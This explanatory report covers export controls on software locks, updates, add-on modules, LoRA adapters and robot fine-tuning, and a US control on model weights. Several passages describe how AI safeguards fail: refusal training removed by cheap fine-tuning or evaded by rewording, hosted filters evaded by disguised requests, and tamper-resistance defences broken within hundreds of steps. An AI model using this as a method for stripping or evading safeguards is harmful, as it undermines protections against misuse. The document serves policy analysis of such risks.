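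Controlling the key works only if the key is separate from the item, scarce and held by the maker. The E4's lock failed because the owner already had the full sensor and needed no secret that only FLIR could supply. Nvidia's unlocking code was separate from the card and under Nvidia's control until the company released it by mistake. The code was then no longer scarce, because one file worked for many owners. A router key tied to one serial number is much safer in this respect, because publishing it unlocks only that router.

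The maker has to hold the key so that it can apply for a licence and refuse the customer. It also has to know exactly what the lock prevents. A drive maker can easily check this by measuring the output frequency and confirming that it stops at 599 Hz.

The maker of the warehouse robots could likewise ship the person-following function locked and issue a separate key for each robot. A military unit that took over the warehouse would then have to ask the maker for keys, unless the logistics company had already unlocked the function so the robots could follow its own staff.

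However, export law would not require a licence for those keys, because the key entries cover only functions that another entry controls, and robots that follow people are not on the list. The maker could refuse the unit under company policy or because a catch-all clause applied.

### Refusal training

AI developers often hold back a model's dangerous abilities without removing them. In refusal training, the developer gives the model examples in which it declines dangerous requests, such as a request for help making a nerve agent. The developer can also run filters, separate programs that check requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. A company can therefore offer one model under two names with different safeguards, as Anthropic does with Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

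If the customer receives the weights, refusal training meets none of the conditions for controlling a key. Suppose the maker trains the robots' onboard model to refuse instructions to follow anyone who is not on the warehouse staff. The model is still able to follow strangers. The owner can remove the refusals by using ordinary training software to fine-tune the model on the owner's footage, or may get past them just by rewording the instruction.

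A government would have no useful unlocking key to list, because listing the training software would affect nearly everyone who works on AI, and listing the footage would be absurd. Research on weights that resist retraining could eventually bring models closer to meeting the standard for thermal cameras. Until then, if customers can hold a model's weights, it makes more sense to classify those weights by what the model can do without its refusals.

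Developers can measure some of what a model could do once unlocked by testing a version that has had no refusal training. The result is less reliable than the maximum calculated for a modular camera, which depends on a fixed list of plug-ins. Anyone can write a new module for a model, so a test on the day of sale gives only a minimum for what the model could do.

### Filters on the maker's servers

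Filters come much closer to a lock that export law could use, provided that the weights stay on the maker's servers. The key is a setting in the customer's account that is separate from the model, applies only to that customer, and stays under the maker's control. This closely resembles cryptographic activation, which also covers a mechanism that the manufacturer ties to one customer.

But when the maker changes the setting, it does not have to send the customer anything that resembles a token. An entry modelled on 5A002.b might therefore have nothing to cover, and a government would probably have to require a licence for the change itself. Whether access to a hosted model is an export is a separate question.

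Filters can also miss the use they are meant to block, a problem that made Nvidia's limit hard to design. Nvidia's card had to detect mining from a pattern of calculations, and a filter has to detect a dangerous request from its content. A customer who disguises the request may get the answer without any change to the account. Unlike Nvidia, the maker can correct the filter for every customer at once, because customers have no old copy to keep using.

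This protection depends on keeping the weights secure. Anyone who steals them gets the model without the filters and can then train away its refusals. An official who classified a hosted model in the form in which it was sold would therefore need to inspect the maker's security as well as its filters.

A developer could also try to leave a dangerous ability out of the main model and put it in an adapter for approved customers. Customers would need the adapter to use the ability, much like the plug-in for a high-speed camera. They could copy the adapter, though the developer could use encryption to tie it to particular chips. Separating the ability from the main model is harder, because a model that can find a flaw in a program in order to repair it already has much of the skill needed to attack that program.

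## Software updates and add-on modules as exports in their own right

A maker that sends an adapter or a new version of its software to a customer abroad is making a new export. It has to classify the file and check whether it needs a licence, just as it did for the original machine. This is quick for the warehouse robots because their software is EAR99, so an update needs a licence only if a clause on forbidden uses or users applies. If the software were on the control list, the maker could need a licence even to send a fix for a fault.

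### The American exception for error fixes

A licence exception is a standing permission to export without applying for a licence. The one for software updates is in § 740.13(c) of the EAR, reproduced in eCFR's *Technology and software—unrestricted (TSU)*. It has four conditions:

- The exporter sent the original software abroad lawfully.
- The update is "limited to correction of errors" in that software.
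- The update goes only to the consignee (the recipient) that received the original.
- The update does not "enhance the functional capacities of the original software".

The reasoning is that the recipient already has this software lawfully, and a fix only makes it work as intended.

Suppose the robots' software were on the control list and the maker relied on this exception. A flaw lets strangers on the warehouse network watch through the robots' cameras, and the maker writes a patch to fix it. The patch corrects an error and adds nothing, so it qualifies. A security update that added a fingerprint login probably would not, even though it would also make the robots safer.

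A speed improvement is harder to judge, because the paragraph does not define "functional capacities". If the manual specifies a route in 50 milliseconds and a fault has slowed the software to 200 milliseconds, restoring the specified speed is a fix. If a better algorithm cuts the time to 20 milliseconds, a cautious maker would apply for a licence. The maker could argue that the robots still do the same job, but that argument is weak because many control list entries are based on speed.

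An update that adds a new skill, such as following a person, clearly fails the test because it is not limited to correcting errors. The new skill also disqualifies anything else in the same file, so the maker of a release with forty fixes and one new skill would have to send the fixes separately and test two versions.

Makers can't always separate a fix to an AI model from an enhancement. Suppose the onboard model mistakes people in dark coats for shelving, and the maker retrains it on more pictures of people. Retraining corrects a dangerous error, but it may also make the model better at detecting people at night and in the street. The maker can measure the change, but the exception sets no limit on how much a related ability may improve before the update counts as an enhancement.

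The exception covers software, but BIS's 2025 entry for model weights classified them as technology. Another paragraph of § 740.13 allows revised copies of technology only if the revisions are "solely editorial" and add no content. Retraining a model is very unlikely to meet that condition.

The rule about the original consignee prevents the maker from using the exception to patch robots for a new owner, such as a military unit that buys them from the logistics company. But if the unit takes over the warehouse and keeps the old account, the maker may keep sending updates without noticing the change. § 740.13 has stricter record-keeping rules for the software that operates certain explosives detectors and scanners for concealed objects, requiring exporters who send it under that section to record the end user, the intended use and the location of the equipment. A similar requirement for robot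 updates would at least give the maker a reason to ask who has the robots.

### A different test for encryption updates

For encryption products, the EAR use a test that is easier to apply to frequent updates. Under BIS's *Encryption commodities, software, and technology (ENC)*, the maker of an already classified product needs a new classification if it changes the encryption functions, such as the algorithms, or other features that affect whether the product qualifies for the exception, such as how much encrypted data it can handle per second. Ordinary patches, upgrades and new releases do not require a new classification.

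A router maker can therefore add a new menu or a better fault report without asking BIS. In 2000 a maker could even lengthen its encryption keys from 56 to 168 bits without another review, provided it sent the government a letter, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Policy Q&A* (2000). (The bureau is now called BIS.)

This approach lets officials ignore improvements unrelated to the reason for control. But it works only if the government has already decided which features matter, as it has for encryption but not for general-purpose robots.

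### Updates for Huawei's phones and networks

In May 2019 the United States added Huawei, a Chinese maker of phones and telecommunications equipment, and 68 of its non-U.S. affiliates to the Entity List. Sellers then needed a licence to supply them with anything subject to the EAR, and licence exceptions do not normally apply to listed companies. Even a bug fix could therefore need a licence. Many people already owned Huawei phones that ran American software, and some small American carriers used Huawei equipment in their networks.

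BIS responded with a temporary general licence, which let companies continue certain dealings with Huawei without applying for individual licences. The *Temporary General License* (2019) ran from 20 May to 19 August 2019. It covered transactions needed to maintain existing networks and equipment, including software updates and patches, if the parties had signed binding contracts by 16 May. It also covered support for existing handsets.

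BIS extended the licence in August 2019 and added 46 more Huawei affiliates to the Entity List. Cooley's *Commerce Department Extends Huawei Reprieve, Adds 46 Affiliates* (2019) explains that the extended licence allowed bug fixes, patches and other necessary updates as long as they did not enhance the software's functional capabilities. This test is almost the same as the one in § 740.13(c). According to BIS's *Temporary General License* (2020), companies also had to keep certifications and other records of how they used the licence.

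BIS (2019) extended the licence in August until 18 November, and several more extensions followed. BIS's May 2020 rule set 13 August 2020 as the final end date. The Commerce Department warned companies at the time to work out how the end of the licence would affect them and to prepare applications, according to AJOT's *DOC issues expected final 90-day extension of temporary general license authorizations* (2020).

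The licence lapsed on that date, and BIS's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020) formally removed it a week later. Thompson Hine's *Commerce Confirms Expiration of Temporary General License for Huawei Transactions* (2020) reports that a permanent authorisation replaced it. The new authorisation covers only security research critical to keeping existing networks reliable, so it does not allow general support for phones.

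When updates end, flaws that researchers discover later may stay unpatched. Attackers can also study a patch for one phone to find the same flaw in phones that have not received the patch. Unpatched flaws harm a phone's owner more directly than its manufacturer. The harm is hard to measure, because a phone hacked through an unpatched flaw looks much like any other hacked phone. Huawei could write some patches itself, because Google publishes the core of Android and the EAR do not cover most public software.

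The main argument for ending support is that carriers that can patch their Huawei equipment indefinitely have less reason to replace it. When the Commerce Department announced the final extension, it said it was still assessing the security implications of companies that had not moved away from Huawei. The case for allowing fixes seems stronger for phones, because a patch for an old handset gives Huawei no new product to sell.

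Blocking software updates to robots can also put people at risk of injury. If BIS put the logistics company on the Entity List for lending some of its robots to an army, the maker could be barred from fixing safety faults in the robots that the company's warehouse staff work beside.

### Intrusion software and the people who study it

In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to control tools for breaking into computers. Their main concern was commercial spyware such as FinFisher. They defined "intrusion software" as software designed or modified to avoid a device's monitoring tools or defeat its protections. The software must also extract or change data, or alter the normal running of a program so that the program carries out instructions from outside.

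The entries cover the systems and software used to create, deliver or control intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not intrusion software itself. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Changes made to the lists* explains that every instance of intrusion software is different, and that if it were controlled, any infected device could be an export violation. For example, a traveller might have broken the law by flying home with an infected phone.

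An ordinary update tool also delivers outside code that changes how a program runs. Just Security, an American law and policy site, warned that governments would struggle to write rules that covered FinFisher but not automatic updaters or information about security flaws. Bratus (2015), in *The Wassenaar Arrangement's intent fallacy*, argued that defining software by its technical abilities, regardless of intent, does not work for software in general. An emergency patch can alter a running program much as an attack does, and the main difference may be that the owner wants the patch.

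Researchers worried most about the control on technology. A researcher who found a flaw in a foreign company's product might send the company a working demonstration, which could count as technology for developing intrusion software. Privacy International's *Export controls and the implications for security research tools* reports that officials involved in the drafting had never intended to cover legitimate research tools. But researchers could not safely rely on that intention if the law's wording was broader.

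BIS proposed an American version in May 2015 and received more than 260 comments, according to The Cipher Brief's *The Likely Impact of New Guidelines on Corporate Cybersecurity*. It did not adopt that proposal, and did not publish a revised version with a new licence exception until October 2021.

The Wassenaar members narrowed their controls on intrusion software in December 2017, as Grooten (2017) reported in *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement*. The 2013 entries covered software for "communication with" intrusion software, which could describe many ordinary security tools. The UK government's list now refers to "command and control" instead. It also exempts vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response from the technology controls, so a researcher can send details of a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it.

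The UK list includes a separate exemption for software that is designed only to provide updates or upgrades. It has two conditions:

- The update must work only with the authorisation of the receiving system's owner or administrator.
- The updated software must not be intrusion software or a listed tool for creating, delivering or controlling it.

Unlike the American exception for error fixes, this exemption does not limit how much an update may improve a product, as long as the updated product is not itself one of the controlled kinds of software. It exempts only the tool that delivers the update, so the exporter may still need a licence for the update's contents if they match another list entry.

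A rule based on the result would be easier to apply to robots than one based on enhancement, because officials could check the updated robot against the control list. But the list does not cover robots that follow people, so the rule would allow both the new skill and the security patch. Requiring the owner's authorisation would not help either. It protects owners from spyware that somebody else installs, but a military unit that owns the robots would authorise the skill.

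### Products with an empty slot

A third party's module needs a way to connect to the product, and in the 1990s American officials tried to control that connection for encryption. BIS's *Definitions of Terms* still defines an "open cryptographic interface" as a mechanism designed to let a customer or another party insert encryption "without the intervention, help or assistance of the manufacturer or its agents". Unlike a product with dormant encryption, a product with an open interface may contain no encryption at all.

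The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes US export controls meant to slow the spread of strong encryption so that intelligence agencies could continue to read foreign communications. The government treated most encryption products as munitions but was more lenient with mass-market programs whose keys were only 40 bits long. To qualify, a program also had to prevent users and other programs from altering its encryption.

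A 40-bit key has 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used one $83,000 graphics computer to test about 830,000 keys a second. Testing every key at that rate would take about 15 days, and the student found the right one in eight days.

Foreign customers had good reason to want stronger encryption, and hundreds of foreign products offered it. If American companies had been free to sell programs with an empty slot for encryption, these customers could have bought one and added a foreign module. The State Department and the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, therefore controlled products with such "sockets" even if they contained no encryption, regarding the capability as latent. The munitions list did not mention these products, but vendors generally accepted the controls.

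The policy affected products that had little to do with secret messages. Kerberos, a program that checks the identity of computer users, could also encrypt their connections. To avoid export problems, most sites that distributed it removed the encryption code and every instruction that called it. One company that sold a modular product could not find a sensible way to make it exportable, so its American customers also received weaker encryption.

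Companies could also avoid the control on slots. An American company could apparently sell the source code of a program without encryption to a friendly foreign company, which could add encryption and resell the program. Anyone who has a program's source code can insert a new function, whether or not the developer provided a slot for it.

### How Microsoft closed the slot

Microsoft wanted Windows to accept encryption modules from other companies without making Windows itself subject to the strictest export controls. It therefore digitally signed each module it approved, and Windows checked the signature before using the module. This prevented customers from adding modules that Microsoft had not signed. Microsoft's *Getting CSPs Signed* explains that this arrangement separated the controls on a module from those on Windows and left the module's vendor to deal with the restrictions on encryption.

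The same division applied to the tools for developers. According to IEEE's *Microsoft Crypto API Project Report*, Microsoft expected its kit for writing programs that used the modules to be free of export control, but did not expect this of its kit for writing the modules.

Chappell notes in *CSP Signatures* that a foreign user with the means and the will could get around the slot's signature check by altering ADVAPI32, a Windows system file. The check was still an obstacle for an ordinary company that did not want to run an altered version of Windows.

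### What remains of the rule

In October 2000 the government relaxed the rules on encryption exports to the European Union and eight other countries, including Australia and Japan. Companies could now export open cryptographic interfaces to customers in those countries under a licence exception (Federal Register, 2000). The government's guidance at the time accepted digital signatures as one way to close an interface.

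Part of the old restriction remains. An exporter must submit a classification request for a product with an open cryptographic interface, and can then sell it under the exception only to customers located or headquartered in countries on a favoured list. BIS's *When a license is required* confirms that sales to all other customers need a licence, including, for example, sales to a private bank in Brazil. If a product instead contains encryption that the user can easily change, the exporter needs a licence outside those countries only for government customers and the most heavily restricted destinations, according to the same chart.

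The definition of an open interface excludes any interface that offers a set of algorithms and key lengths that nobody can change. It also excludes general programming interfaces that accept functions of any kind and contain no encryption themselves. Without this second exclusion, the rule could cover almost any computer that lets its owner install a program.

### Robots and models as products with slots

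The warehouse robots' arms can accept new programs almost by definition, because an arm counts as a robot under the control lists only if the user can program it. The UK government calls this "user-accessible programmability" and defines it as a facility that lets the user insert, change or replace programs without rewiring the machine. Setting function controls or entering parameters does not count, so loading a new stacking routine is programming but choosing a shelf number is not.

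Plain-language instructions make the distinction less clear. The EAR defines a program as a sequence of instructions in, or "convertible into", a form that a computer can execute. A page that tells the robots how to find and follow a person arguably meets that definition, because the onboard model converts it into movement. The slot would then include the text box where a warehouse manager types instructions.

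A government could copy the definition of an open cryptographic interface and replace "cryptographic" with "person-following". But the robots' interface also accepts routines for stacking, cleaning and counting, so it would probably fall under the exclusion for general interfaces. If the government dropped the exclusion, the rule would also cover an ordinary laptop that could run person-following software.

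The maker could instead follow Microsoft and allow only modules that it has signed. It would then know who wrote each module and could refuse to sign one. A signature shows that the maker approved a file and that nobody has altered it since, but it doesn't show what the owner will do with the file. The maker could easily approve a module for following workers with a cart, for example.

Signatures would be even less useful for a model whose weights the owner holds, because the owner can run the weights with software that doesn't check signatures and load any compatible adapter. If the maker hosts the model, it decides which adapters to accept, but it still has to accept new instructions because customers use the model by giving it instructions.

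A government could also list dangerous modules directly. This would leave the robots' interface alone but require the government to describe each kind of module in advance. In the United States, it would also have to decide whether the exception for mass-market software should apply. That exception covers software that shops sell to the public from stock and that users can install without much help, and it allows exports to all but a few countries. Its conditions mention sales over the counter, by mail order and by telephone, but not downloads, so they would be a poor fit for skill modules sold online.

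### Should governments control the slot?

The best reason to control a module slot is that the control also affects modules that do not exist yet. Officials need to deal only with the robot's maker, when it exports the robot. They do not have to predict what modules will be written next year or have authority over the modules' developers.

Evidence from the 1990s gives some support for this argument. The National Research Council concluded that American controls had slowed the use of encryption abroad, partly because few foreign companies sold general-purpose programs with encryption built in. Customers could have avoided the controls more easily if they had been able to freely combine American programs with foreign modules. But the council also noted that few people used encryption in the United States either, so the controls may not have been the main reason for its limited use elsewhere.

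The main objection to controlling products that accept add-on modules is that nearly every general-purpose computer and AI model does. Controlling them all would require licences for an enormous amount of harmless trade, and a country that sold them without restrictions would gain customers. The restrictions could also affect buyers at home. In the 1990s American information technology companies made about half their sales abroad, so many found it cheaper to make one product with weak encryption for everyone.

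Vendors could close the encryption slot in most products without ruining them. For example, people can still edit letters in a word processor that doesn't accept add-on encryption. But a robot that can't accept new routines is much less useful to a warehouse whose work changes, and a general model that can't accept new instructions loses most of its generality.

A control on slots for add-on modules is more reasonable if the slot accepts only a narrow and recognisable kind of module. The UK military list already covers a physical example, certain "gun-mountings" designed to attach a gun to a vehicle, aircraft, vessel or structure. A government could similarly control a software interface designed to connect a robot to a weapon's aiming system. Warehouse robots do not need such an interface. But this control would not stop a military unit from using warehouse robots to follow people, because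 the robots can do that with their ordinary cameras and wheels.

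## How an AI model is given a new use

The warehouse robots already have the cameras and wheels they need to follow people, so a military unit would only have to change how the onboard model uses them. It could retrain all the model's weights, load an adapter alongside the existing weights, or give the model new instructions. Retraining produces a new file as large as the original model. An adapter may be a thousand times smaller, and instructions may fit on a page.

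### Full fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning starts with a finished model and a set of examples of the new behaviour. A training program runs the model on a few examples, measures how far its output is from the desired output, and calculates a small change to each weight that would reduce the error. It then makes those changes and moves on to the next few examples. Each round is called a step, and a run may take hundreds or thousands of steps.

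Fine-tuning all of a model's weights produces a second complete model. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion weights and takes up 350 GB (Hu, Shen and colleagues, *LoRA*, 2021). A company that fine-tuned it separately for 100 customers would have to store 35 TB.

A model's files are smaller if the developer stores each weight with fewer bits. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, whose weights anyone can download, has about 120 billion weights but uses about four bits for most of them, so it takes up about 60 GB. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) puts its downloads at over 3 million a month.

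### Low-rank adapters

Most of a model's weights sit in large tables of numbers called matrices, by which the model multiplies its inputs. Hu and colleagues suspected that a new task requires only a fairly simple change to each matrix, which much smaller matrices could describe. Their method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original matrix W alone and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A:

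new matrix = W + BA

Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a common size in models with about 7 billion weights. It contains 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 weights. In an adapter of rank 8, B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. The formula in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the adapter 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 weights, about 0.4% of the number in W. The product BA has the same dimensions as W, so the adapter can change every weight in W, but only in the limited patterns that eight columns and eight rows can produce.

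Training begins with every number in B set to zero, so BA is also zero and the model at first behaves as it did before. The program then adjusts only A and B. After training, the owner can load the adapter beside the base model, swap it for another, or merge it by adding BA to W. A merged model is a single full-sized file that runs as fast as the original, and subtracting BA restores W.

An adapter often changes only some of a model's matrices, which makes it smaller still. Hu and colleagues made one for GPT-3 that took up 35 MB, a ten-thousandth the size of the full model. With such adapters, the company with 100 customers would need about 354 GB of storage instead of 35 TB.

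The robots' onboard model has 7 billion weights. If each weight takes two bytes and the adapter changes two matrices in each of 32 layers, the sizes are roughly as follows:

| Method | What changes | Size of the new file | Does it work without the base model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | All 7 billion weights | 14 GB | Yes |
| Rank-8 adapter, kept separate | Nothing in the original file, but the adapter adds 4.2 million weights | 8 MB | No |
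| Rank-8 adapter, merged | The weights in 64 matrices | 14 GB | Yes |
| Written instructions | No weights | A few kilobytes | No, but another capable model may do |

A law that measured the size of a change would miss most adapters. It might also treat the same adapter differently depending on whether the owner had merged it into the model.

A separate adapter is useless without its base model. It generally doesn't work in a different model, even one with matrices of the same size, because the weights it adjusts play a different role there. An exporter who sends only the adapter sends almost none of the combined model's abilities, but possibly the one a government cares about. That matters only if the recipient already has the base model, which an official can't tell from the adapter.

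### What retraining costs

Fine-tuning a large model can cost less than $100. Suppose an owner fine-tunes a model with 70 billion weights on 100 million tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight for each token, this takes 4.2 × 10^19 operations, or about 29 hours on one Nvidia H100 at 40% of its peak speed on 16-bit numbers. At $3 an hour, renting the chip would cost about $90. The weights take up 140 GB and an H100 has 80 GB of memory, so in practice the owner would use several chips for a shorter time, at a similar total cost.

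Training also needs much more memory than running a model, because the program keeps extra numbers for every weight it adjusts. For GPT-3, adapters reduced the memory needed for training from 1.2 TB to 350 GB and made training about 25% faster. Adapters therefore help mainly by letting people train on cheaper hardware.

The $90 does not include collecting the examples or hiring somebody who knows how to use them, which will probably cost more than the chips. But $90 is tiny compared with the cost of building the model. If the developer trained the model on 15 trillion tokens, the owner's retraining takes 1/150,000 of the original computing power, far below the EU's one-third guideline.

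### Skills written as instructions

A capable model may not need new weights for a new use. In October 2025 Anthropic introduced Agent Skills. A skill is a folder containing a text file of instructions and, if needed, programs and reference documents. The model initially receives only each skill's name and a short description. When a request matches the description, the model loads the full instructions and can run the programs. A skill for filling in customs forms, for example, might contain a page of advice, a list of tariff codes and a program that checks the totals.

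Such a folder depends less on a particular base model than an adapter does, because its instructions are in ordinary language that another capable model can often follow. A weak model may not be able to follow them, so whether the folder works as a skill can depend on which model the machine runs.

Words are often too vague to instruct a robot. Paxton (2026), in *In-Context Learning Results Hint at a “GPT Moment” for Robotics*, gives the example of asking a robot to put away the groceries, which does not specify exactly where the milk goes. A demonstration shows the movement precisely. Some new robot models accept a demonstration as part of their instructions, much as a chatbot accepts a sample letter. *Rewolucja w robotyce?* (Wojciechowska, 2026) reports that GEN-1.5, a model from Generalist AI, attempts a new task after one demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds, without retraining.

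Attempts can fail, and one short demonstration will not teach a robot every job. But if this method becomes reliable, a module for a new use could be a clip a few seconds long.

### Teaching robots new tasks

The robots' onboard model is a vision-language-action model. One part converts camera images into numbers, a language model combines them with the written instruction, and another part produces commands for the motors. The developer trains the whole model on recordings of many robots doing many tasks, and an owner can then fine-tune it on a few more recordings.

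Ferchau, Pommer and Axenie tested this on an industrial arm in *On the Efficiency of LoRA Fine-Tuning for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026). They started with π0, a model with about 3.2 billion weights, and chose four assembly tasks, such as putting a bolt into a hexagonal recess and pressing a bearing into its housing. A person performed each task 200 times by moving a small copy of the arm, and the real arm imitated its movements. The 800 recordings totaled about 5.5 hours.

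They then let the robot try each task 20 times and scored the average share of each task's steps that it completed:

| Training | Average progress |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.76 |
| Rank-32 adapters, with the image-processing part fully retrained | 0.74 |
| Rank-32 adapters throughout | 0.43 |
| Rank-32 adapters, with the image-processing part unchanged | 0.14 |

The difference between 0.76 and 0.74 was not statistically significant. The version that scored 0.74 trained on a single consumer graphics card with 24 GB of memory, while full fine-tuning needed a data-centre chip. But the change still involved 15% as many weights as full fine-tuning. The original model had never worked with this arm and these cameras, and apparently had to learn to interpret the cameras' images.

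An owner who keeps the same robot may need to change much less. In *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026), Syed, Jakobsson and colleagues adapted a robot arm to instructions worded differently from those in its training. Their adapter, with only 0.04% as many trained weights as full fine-tuning, succeeded in 21 of 30 attempts, compared with 22 for full fine-tuning. The adapter did better than full fine-tuning in five new scenes, with 11 to 23 successes out of 30 compared with 2 to 11. Rewording an instruction is a smaller change than teaching a new job, so 0.04% is probably near the low end of what a new use requires.

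Developers are also reducing the number of demonstrations a robot needs to learn a new task. In June 2025 Google DeepMind released a model that runs on the robot and can learn new tasks from 50 to 100 demonstrations. Nvidia's GR00T 2, which the company presented on 9 November 2026, needs five per task, according to Le Fil Robotique's *NVIDIA GR00T 2 transfère des compétences humaines aux robots* (2026). These numbers come from different robots and tasks, so they do not measure the rate of progress precisely.

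The results are still uneven. *MolmoAct2* (2026) reports that the fine-tuned model of the same name succeeded in 50.1% of attempts on average across eight real-world tasks, 15 percentage points more than the next best model. A factory would not accept a robot that drops half its bolts, but a unit that wants robots to follow people might accept that failure rate, because a robot that loses someone can try again.

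For a narrow task, an owner may not need a large base model. Le Fil Robotique's *De 12 à 200 démonstrations* (2026) describes teaching a cheap robot arm to pick up an object among distractors and put it elsewhere. ACT, a small model trained from scratch, succeeded in 1 of 40 attempts after 12 demonstrations and 37 of 40 after 100. Controlling every large robot model would therefore not prevent people from teaching robots simple skills. It would have more effect on tasks that require a robot to understand varied instructions or unfamiliar places.

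### Where modules come from and what they reveal

People often download modules instead of making them. *Semantic-guided LoRA Parameters Generation* (2025) notes that Hugging Face and Civitai, two websites for sharing AI models, offer a growing number of ready-made adapters. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026), Hugging Face had more than two million public models by 2025, and its users increasingly published adapters and other modified versions of them.

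Some robot makers also run marketplaces for add-ons. Universal Robots, which makes the arm that Ferchau and colleagues used, runs a catalogue of other companies' grippers, cameras and software for its arms. Unitree, a Chinese maker of humanoid and four-legged robots, opened an app store in December 2025 where owners can download new movements. A seller in such a store need not know who the buyer is or what the buyer's robots do.

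An official classifying an adapter would find it hard to tell what it is for. The file is a list of numbers, sometimes with labels that show which matrices they change. Its name and description may help, but anyone can change them. The official would have to load the adapter into the right base model and test it. Testing could reveal whether the robots follow people better, but an ability that nobody thought to test might go unnoticed.

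Full-sized files pose a similar problem, although comparing one with the original model can show how much has changed and where. Casper and colleagues describe methods researchers have developed to infer from weights alone which models descend from which. These methods could help an investigator trace a military model back to a civilian one, but they would not show what the later training was for.

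Written skills are much easier to read than adapters, but a warehouse or a military unit could use the same instructions for following a person. An adapter trained on footage of workers could be just as ambiguous, even if an official had a complete record of its training.

### Can developers make weights resist a new use?

Further training can remove the safeguards of any model whose weights are open, so developers can only try to make removal slow and expensive. Some add defences after the main training, for instance by training the model against simulated attempts to change it. Developers of these methods often report that the defences withstand thousands of steps of fine-tuning. In tests by outsiders, the best have lasted only several hundred steps, according to Casper and colleagues.

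In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, five of which had extra defences of this kind. None kept its safeguards, and the altered models retained most of their general abilities. These defences would therefore not meet a standard like the one for thermal cameras, which must stop working if the owner removes a certain part.

A more promising approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. For some models, they first removed documents related to biological threats. A program searched every document for terms on a blocklist. The strictest version discarded any document with at least two of these terms, about 8% to 9% of all documents. In a milder version, a small AI model also reviewed some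 of the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as the training.

The filtered models knew much less about the removed subjects and did about as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated tests. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as defences added after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles did not bring the knowledge back either, which matters because honest customers might otherwise weaken a safeguard by accident.

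The fine-tuning test took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, which would cost about $100 at $3 per chip-hour. The models resisted this cheap attempt, but a government could spend much more.

In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) later tested two of the same models under different conditions and found that the filtered model's advantage nearly vanished and, in some comparisons, reversed. Their results show that a regulator could not certify a model as resistant just because its developer had removed the dangerous documents, although their runs were much shorter than those of O'Brien and colleagues and do not show that filtering is useless.

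Rathi and Radford (2026) tried a more precise filter, using medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, they removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, so a history article could lose a sentence about surgery and keep the rest. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they removed whole documents, the fraction was about 1/30.

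In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with active suppression. After every 50 steps of normal training, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed medical documents, which made the model worse at predicting them. They counted how many tokens of medical text each model needed to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. At about 1 billion weights, a model with filtering alone needed 0.10 million tokens, and a model with both needed 2.09 million.

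Suppression thus made relearning about 20 times slower, and the slowdown was greater in larger models. But 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the model's original training data, and by the same estimate as before, an H100 would train on them in about half a minute, compared with less than two seconds for the model with filtering alone. The suppressed model remained worse at medical questions even after it had caught up at predicting medical text, so half a minute of training would not fully restore its medical ability.

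These filters don't stop a model from using information it is given later. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biological threats, and the filtered models did well when given a passage containing the answer to each one. A skill folder with the right documents could therefore replace some of the missing knowledge without changing the model's weights. This objection to filtering is weaker if the documents are easy to find, because someone who already has them gains less from the model.

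According to Casper and colleagues, filtering works best when developers remove material on a whole field of science, and less well against general tendencies such as rudeness. It is unclear whether filtering can separate closely related skills, such as attacking and defending computer networks. The robots have the same problem, because removing every picture of a person from their training data would make them unsafe around warehouse staff.

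## Model weights as a listed item: the US control of 2025–2026

Fine-tuning is cheap because someone else has already paid to train the original weights. A government that wants to limit what people do with a model can therefore try to control those weights before anyone else receives them. The United States did this in January 2025 by adding entry 4E091 to its control list. BIS never enforced the entry and removed it in November 2026, so there are no licences or refusals to judge it by. But to write the entry, BIS had to decide when a modified model is still the controlled one, and regulators will have to decide the same thing for any later control on weights.

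### What the entry covered

Entry 4E091 covered closed weights from any model trained with 10^26 or more operations. BIS chose to control the weights because a model's architecture and code are often public or fairly easy to reconstruct, but produce meaningless output without trained weights. Training new weights at this scale takes thousands of advanced chips and several months.

Exporters needed a licence to export the listed weights to any country. In most cases BIS would apply a presumption of denial, for two reasons. A single leak could give a group such as a terrorist organisation permanent use of everything the model can do. A leak would also be very hard to contain, because people can copy weights with ordinary computers.

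An exception let companies from the United States and 18 allied countries and territories, including Germany, Japan and Taiwan, receive the weights without an individual licence. They could use it anywhere except Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, provided that they stored the weights in a facility that met certain security conditions. The exception depended on where a company had its headquarters, so a Brazilian carmaker couldn't use it for its factory in Germany.

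The entry also covered many weights trained abroad. American law can apply to a foreign product if a plant made it with American technology. BIS extended this to AI by treating a data centre as the plant and its chips as major components. A French company that trained a model in France on controlled Nvidia chips would have needed American permission to send the weights to an Indian customer. The rule would not have covered a model trained entirely on chips outside American jurisdiction, but BIS had found that many foreign developers used chips made with American technology.

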